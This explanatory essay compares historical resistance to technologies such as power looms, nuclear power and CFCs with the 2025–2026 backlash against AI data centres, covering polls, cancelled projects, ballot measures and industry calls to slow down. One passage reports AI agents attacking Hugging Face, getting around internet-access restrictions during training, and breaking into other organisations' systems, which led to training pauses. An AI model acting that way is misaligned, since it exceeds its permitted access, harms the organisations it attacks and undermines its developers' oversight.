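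Europeans still use genetically modified crops despite the ban on growing them. The EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year as animal feed, most of it genetically modified. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Resistance therefore changed where companies developed the crops and where farmers grew them, but had little effect on the total grown worldwide. This case fits Kurzweil's forecast better than nuclear power does.

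### Human cloning

Resistance to human cloning looks like the most complete success. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of babies. The United Nations called for a ban in a nonbinding declaration in 2005, but the United States still has no federal ban. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby has been born.

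Bans on human cloning are weak evidence that societies will give up a valuable technology, because the bans' supporters lost very little. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, so cloning a child would have been extremely dangerous. Few people wanted to do it, and infertile couples already had IVF. Medical researchers gained an alternative in 2006, when scientists found that they could reprogram adult cells without cloning an embryo.

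The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) discusses three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine.

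Geoengineering has the largest stakes. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. That is much larger than the benefit of cloning, but most of it would go to the world as a whole rather than to whoever paid for the work, and it lies mostly in the future. An AI company can sell its product now and keep the revenue, so it has a stronger incentive to go ahead. Challenge trials were delayed. Britain began the first one for Covid in 2021, after vaccines had already passed ordinary trials.

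### The conditions for effective resistance

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damaged the ozone layer, is the clearest example of countries agreeing to abandon a profitable technology. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have phased out about 99% of ozone-damaging chemicals.

| Technology | Main effect of resistance | Production sites | Licence required? | Substitute | Agreement between countries |
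|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | Short local delays | Few at first | No | Hand looms | None |
| Threshing machines | Longer delay in riot areas | Many farms | No | Cheap winter labour | None |
| Nuclear power | Stopped in some countries | Few and visible | Yes | Coal, gas and renewables | None against it |
| Modified crops | Moved outside Europe | Many farms | Yes | Ordinary seed and imports | Within the EU |
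| Human cloning | Banned in many countries | Few laboratories | Banned outright in many | IVF | Partial |
| CFCs | Almost eliminated | Few factories | Quotas | Other chemicals | Nearly universal |

Concentrating a technology in a few sites helps its opponents only when the government is on their side. The Luddites succeeded against scattered workshops that soldiers could not guard, but failed against a few large mills where soldiers could protect the machines. Opponents who act through the law do better when there are few sites, because inspectors can easily find a reactor or a chemical factory.

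Licensing also shifts the burden from a technology's opponents to its owners. Mill owners needed nobody's permission to install power looms, so the weavers had to stop each mill owner separately. A reactor cannot operate without a licence, and at Shoreham one county's refusal was enough to keep a finished plant closed.

A technology is easier to give up when it has a substitute. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and some came to support the Montreal Protocol. A ban without a substitute deprives people of something they want, which gives them a reason to evade it.

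Agreement between countries matters most when the product or the producer can move. Heathcoat could keep making lace by machine after leaving Loughborough, and European farmers could feed their animals genetically modified soya from America. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a manufacturer gained little by moving to one of them.

The most advanced AI meets one of these conditions well, because it depends on a few chip factories and very large data centres, but it meets the others poorly. Most countries require no licence to train a model, no treaty limits AI development, and there is no substitute for the benefits AI developers promise. Governments could introduce licences and agree on a treaty.

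Delaying a technology also helps some opponents more than others. A labourer who kept his winter work for another twenty years got most of what he wanted. Someone who fears that superhuman machines will cause human extinction gains only time, which helps if people use it to make the machines safe or agree on a permanent ban.

These conditions come from a handful of famous cases, which are a poor sample. Historians remember the Luddites because they were violent and lost. Hobsbawm thinks their rapid defeat led people to believe that machine-breaking never worked, although it had delayed new cloth-finishing machines in Wiltshire after 1802. Technologies that people abandoned early leave fewer traces, so histories probably undercount successful resistance.

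Lists of refused technologies have the opposite bias. They include only successful campaigns, and some of the technologies might have failed anyway. Suppose eight of ten successful campaigns targeted technologies that needed licences. That would be little evidence that licensing requirements help opponents if eight of ten failed campaigns did the same. To estimate how often resistance works, researchers would have to list technologies when they are first proposed, record who opposes each one, and track what happens to them all.

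## Polls, protests and blocked projects in 2025 and 2026

Most Americans now oppose building an AI data centre near their homes, and in 2026 local opponents stopped projects worth well over $100 billion. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit, so its opponents can resist it legally in ways the Luddites could not. Even so, the capacity under construction in the United States doubled in a year.

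### What the pollsters asked

In March 2026 Gallup telephoned 1,000 American adults and asked whether they favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favour. Gallup copied the wording from a question about nuclear power that it first asked in 2001. In the same survey 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that figure has never exceeded 63%. Gallup's tables (2026) show the difference in both main parties, with 63% of Republicans opposing a data centre and 43% a nuclear plant, compared with 75% and 57% of Democrats. The nuclear series began long after the disputes that closed the Shoreham nuclear plant, so it doesn't show that data centres are less popular than reactors were then.

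Heatmap, an energy and climate news company, has asked about local data centres four times in a year, in the same words each time. For the latest round, the polling firm Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The answers from each round appear in *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show* (2026) and, for May, in Pluribus News (2026).

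| Heatmap poll | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43% | 42% | 24% |
| February 2026 | 27% | 51% | 37% |
| May 2026 | 21% | 71% | 54% |
| August 2026 | 15% | 75% | 61% |

By August, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'*.

Some polls find much less opposition, largely because they offer a neutral answer. In February and March, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 49% opposed to a local data centre, at about the time Gallup found 71%. Annenberg's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition had risen to 61% by June and July, though a quarter of respondents neither supported nor opposed a data centre. Among people who took a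 side, the polls nearly agree. Early in 2026, opponents made up 65% of this group in Heatmap's poll, 70% in Annenberg's and 72% in Gallup's. By the summer they made up 81% in Annenberg's and 83% in Heatmap's, so the rise is better established than any single percentage.

Opinion may still be unsettled. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that few Americans claim to know a lot about data centres. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published in late November, found a smaller majority than the summer polls did, though the pollster and the question were different.

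Worry about AI itself varies widely between countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans, and the median across the 25 countries was 34%. Pew did not ask about data centres, so its results don't show whether one would be as unpopular in South Korea as in Ohio.

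### Opposing a building and opposing AI

Many people who use AI don't want a data centre nearby. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country over the next decade, compared with 29% of frequent users. But 60% of frequent users opposed a local data centre, almost as many as the 64% of non-users. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%.

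AI use has grown along with opposition to it. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. In Annenberg's summer survey, 59% of American adults had used AI at least a few times in the previous month. Many opponents of data centres are customers of the companies that want to build them, whereas the Luddites, as far as anyone knows, did not buy cloth from the mills they attacked.

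Opponents of data centres have mostly local reasons. When Gallup asked them to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned the resources the centres consume, chiefly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land use or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Only a minority cited AI itself. The head of Embold Research told Pluribus News that the growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs".

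If that is right, companies could buy off some of the opposition. In Echelon Insights' *August 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026), likely voters favoured a local ban by 52% to 33%, but switched to favouring data centres if certain conditions were met, such as terms on electricity rates and property taxes. Cygnal's *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection* found that 85% wanted laws making data centres pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. Who pays may matter more than how much electricity a data centre uses. Caltech researchers told some respondents that a data centre would use as much electricity as 100,000 homes and others that it would use as much as an aluminium smelter, and more than 60% of each group opposed it.

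Yet some of the opposition extends well beyond people's own neighbourhoods. In a Times/Siena poll, 61% opposed new data centres in the United States in general and 38% supported a total ban, according to Cawley (2026), in *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*. A ban would come close to Glendinning's demand that society dismantle computer technology, though a voter could also want one because distant data centres raise electricity prices across a whole region. Voters are divided about who should act. In Annenberg's survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but according to Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers*, most voters did not want Congress involved in disputes over data centres.

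### Projects blocked, delayed and cancelled

Several organisations count the projects that opponents have stopped, and their totals differ by a factor of two or more. Data Center Watch, run by the analyst Miquel Vila at the company 10a Labs, also counts projects that opposition has only delayed. Its first total, for May 2024 to March 2025, was $64 billion. Its later figures appear in Fortune (2026) for 2025, in its own *Q1 2026* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026, and in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) for the second quarter.

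Heatmap counts only cancellations that follow sustained local opposition. For the first quarter of 2026, it initially reported almost 100 contested projects and about 20 cancellations, worth more than $40 billion. In October, after a new survey of public records and financial information, it published a much larger estimate in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026). Relae, which also tracks projects, found that cancellations doubled in the third quarter (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion, a figure unrelated to Data Center Watch's first total.

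| Source of the count | Period | Included | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | May 2024–March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | not given here | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
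| Heatmap, first count | January–March 2026 | Cancelled | about 20 | over $40 billion |
| Heatmap, October count | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | not given here | at least $260 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Adding these rows together would count some projects twice. The counts also show different trends. Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Heatmap attributes half of its $260 billion to the third quarter. Heatmap's figure for that quarter, about $130 billion, is twice Relae's.

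The number of blocked projects depends heavily on whether delays are counted. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database and that most of the others in trouble were late. Opponents may have caused some of these delays, but shortages of power and equipment also hold projects up.

Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose how much their developers plan to invest. But the value of a cancelled proposal can overstate what opponents prevented. Uptime Institute's *UII Update 472* (2026) notes that most cancellations come very early, while a developer is still buying land or seeking planning permission. Some of these projects would have failed anyway, and developers can move others to a town with less opposition. A local vote does not always stop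 construction either. Fortune reported that builders in Saline, Michigan, started work on a $16 billion data centre weeks after residents voted against it.

### Comparing cancellations with spending

Heatmap compared its $260 billion in cancelled projects with forecasts that the largest American technology companies would spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years, while the $800 billion covers one year and includes spending on projects that began earlier. Spread evenly over five years, the $260 billion would have been $52 billion a year, or 6.5% of the $800 billion.

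Other data centre projects are a better comparison for the cancelled ones. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) estimates that the American data centres on which work began in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. On these figures, opposition stopped about one dollar of planned investment for every four that went ahead. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* lists about $3 trillion of American projects due to start between 2026 and 2030, and the cancelled projects equal about 9% of that.

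Cleanview also measures construction directly by checking satellite images for the first foundations and steel, which avoids counting proposals that nobody would have built. Developers started building a record 11.7 gigawatts of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and 8.4 gigawatts in the third, a fall of 28%. The third quarter was still 55% above the same quarter of 2025, and October was the second-busiest month on record.

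Timing may partly explain the fall in the third quarter. Three very large buildings made up 1.6 of the 4.6 gigawatts started in October. If developers had started them a month earlier, the fall would have been only 14%. But the number of buildings started also fell, from 96 to 65, and the timing of a few large projects cannot explain that. The satellite images do not show whether opposition, electricity or ordinary scheduling caused the decline. In total, developers had 58 gigawatts under construction, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating.

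### Moratoria and the November elections

State governments started to restrict data centres in 2026. New York stopped issuing permits for large ones. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had encouraged the industry to come, paused new connections to the power grid during an energy audit, according to *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* by Slade, Stockton and colleagues. The Texas pause is weaker evidence of a backlash, since a state with an overloaded grid might want such an audit anyway. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState reports that opponents around the country turned to ballot measures instead.

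On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The measures varied widely in strength.

| Outcome | Measures |
|---|---|
| Voters passed a full ban | 5 |
| Voters passed a ban with exceptions, or only on large data centres | 12 |
| Voters passed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
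| Voters passed another binding limit, such as a zoning rule | 5 |
| Voters rejected a binding proposal that would have helped a developer | 6 |
| Voters opposed data centres in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Voters rejected a new review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Only 20 of the 40 results were bans or moratoria, although Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that, outside Harwood, voters had either banned construction or halted every planned project. Many of the partial bans apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, but these include the sites that matter most for AI, the largest of which use around 1,000 megawatts. The bans will have less effect on projects already under way, because state law often protects approvals they already hold, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a guide for developers.

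The votes show intense opposition in certain towns, but not necessarily across the country. Slade and colleagues counted about 266,000 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. That is a tiny share of the national electorate, and measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised or a developer is considering a project.

Several critics of data centres won higher office. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the next governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for a pause. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Earlier in the year, the president of Utah's state senate lost his primary.

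Few of these results can be credited to data centres alone. Democrats gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, so many of their candidates would probably have won on other issues. Although Ruddock supports stricter rules, she warns that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and she lists the cost of living and corruption among voters' other concerns. The local measures are better evidence because people voted directly on data centres. The industry's political spending also achieved little, according to Ruddock, who describes a network of pro-AI groups that spent millions of dollars on the elections.

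The federal government still supports the developers. Donald Trump said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", Tom's Hardware reported. In July 2025 he had ordered federal agencies to speed up permits. But local governments control most zoning, and states regulate much of the electricity system, so his support does not give a developer permission to build. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. Together they have 41% of the country's planned data centre capacity.

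Most protests have been peaceful, including 142 demonstrations in 42 states on one weekend in July, but there have also been attacks. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Later that month someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco.

### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

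Some people who build AI also want it to develop more slowly, for reasons other than water or electricity bills. A July 2026 letter from within the industry, "Pacing the Frontier", called for such a slowdown. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

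The companies have also paused some of their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which those models use software tools. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into other organisations' systems.

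Safety failures prompted these pauses, and the companies meant to resume once they had better safeguards. Amodei wants time to make advanced AI safe, whereas Joy wanted researchers to abandon certain fields. A coordinated slowdown might also help leading companies by making them harder to overtake. It would still slow AI research more directly than a local moratorium, since pausing a training run takes effect immediately.

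The incidents cannot explain most of the opposition to data centres. In Heatmap's polls, opposition had risen from 42% to 71% by May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The case for the movement and against it

Supporters see the campaign as a matter of local democracy and fairness. In the Capital B article that Mother Jones republished, Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, says that companies choose "marginalized and predominantly Black communities" for their data centres. Blaine Halverson, who founded a group in western Wisconsin, says that people fear a data centre will change the "soul of their community", according to WXPR's *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public* (2026). His complaint is close to Glendinning's about technology and community, but he asks for tougher local rules, a much smaller demand than hers.

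Critics reply that towns are giving up jobs and tax revenue. Heatmap News reported that one school district supported a Google data centre that would have brought it money, but the project still did not go ahead. Technology companies also say that opponents exaggerate how much water data centres use. Altman has claimed that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. Even if he is right, an average per query is little help in judging the effect on a town that shares its water supply with one very large customer. Tom's Hardware describes a project that used 29 million gallons over 15 months before its neighbours noticed low water pressure.

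The dispute over electricity is more evenly balanced. Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. But a large customer can also help pay for the grid. The utility Entergy says that Meta's payments for its Hyperion site in Louisiana will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Entergy profits from the deal, so that figure needs independent checking. But the argument is sound if the contract makes Meta cover the full cost of the plants built for it.

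### Slower, more expensive or somewhere else

The backlash of 2026 differs from all three forecasts of revolt. De Garis predicted a war over superhuman machines, but most opponents of data centres worry about the effects of the buildings, and the violence has been isolated. Ford predicted that mass unemployment would deprive AI of customers and investment, but both have kept growing. Kurzweil underestimated how many people would object, but he has so far been right that their objections would not stop the growth of computing.

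Opposition is already making data centres more expensive. Developers increasingly have to pay for grid upgrades or generate their own power, and National Law Review predicts that new limits will raise the value and rents of data centres that already have permission. Some projects will move to other states or countries. These moves may do little to slow AI, because a model trained in one state works just as well for customers in another.

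For the same reason, even large local victories might delay AI only slightly. The computing power of the AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If opposition permanently reduced the amount that companies could install by a fifth, they would reach any given level of computing power later by

ln(1/0.8) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.24 years

or about three months. The delay would be longer if opponents kept increasing the share they blocked, or if growth slowed for other reasons. At a growth rate of 30% a year, for example, losing a fifth would cost about ten months.

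The most important political results have yet to take effect. The new governors take office in January 2027, and their pledges mostly concern projects that have not started. A large data centre takes around two years to build, so a moratorium imposed that month would have little effect on the supply of computing power before 2029.
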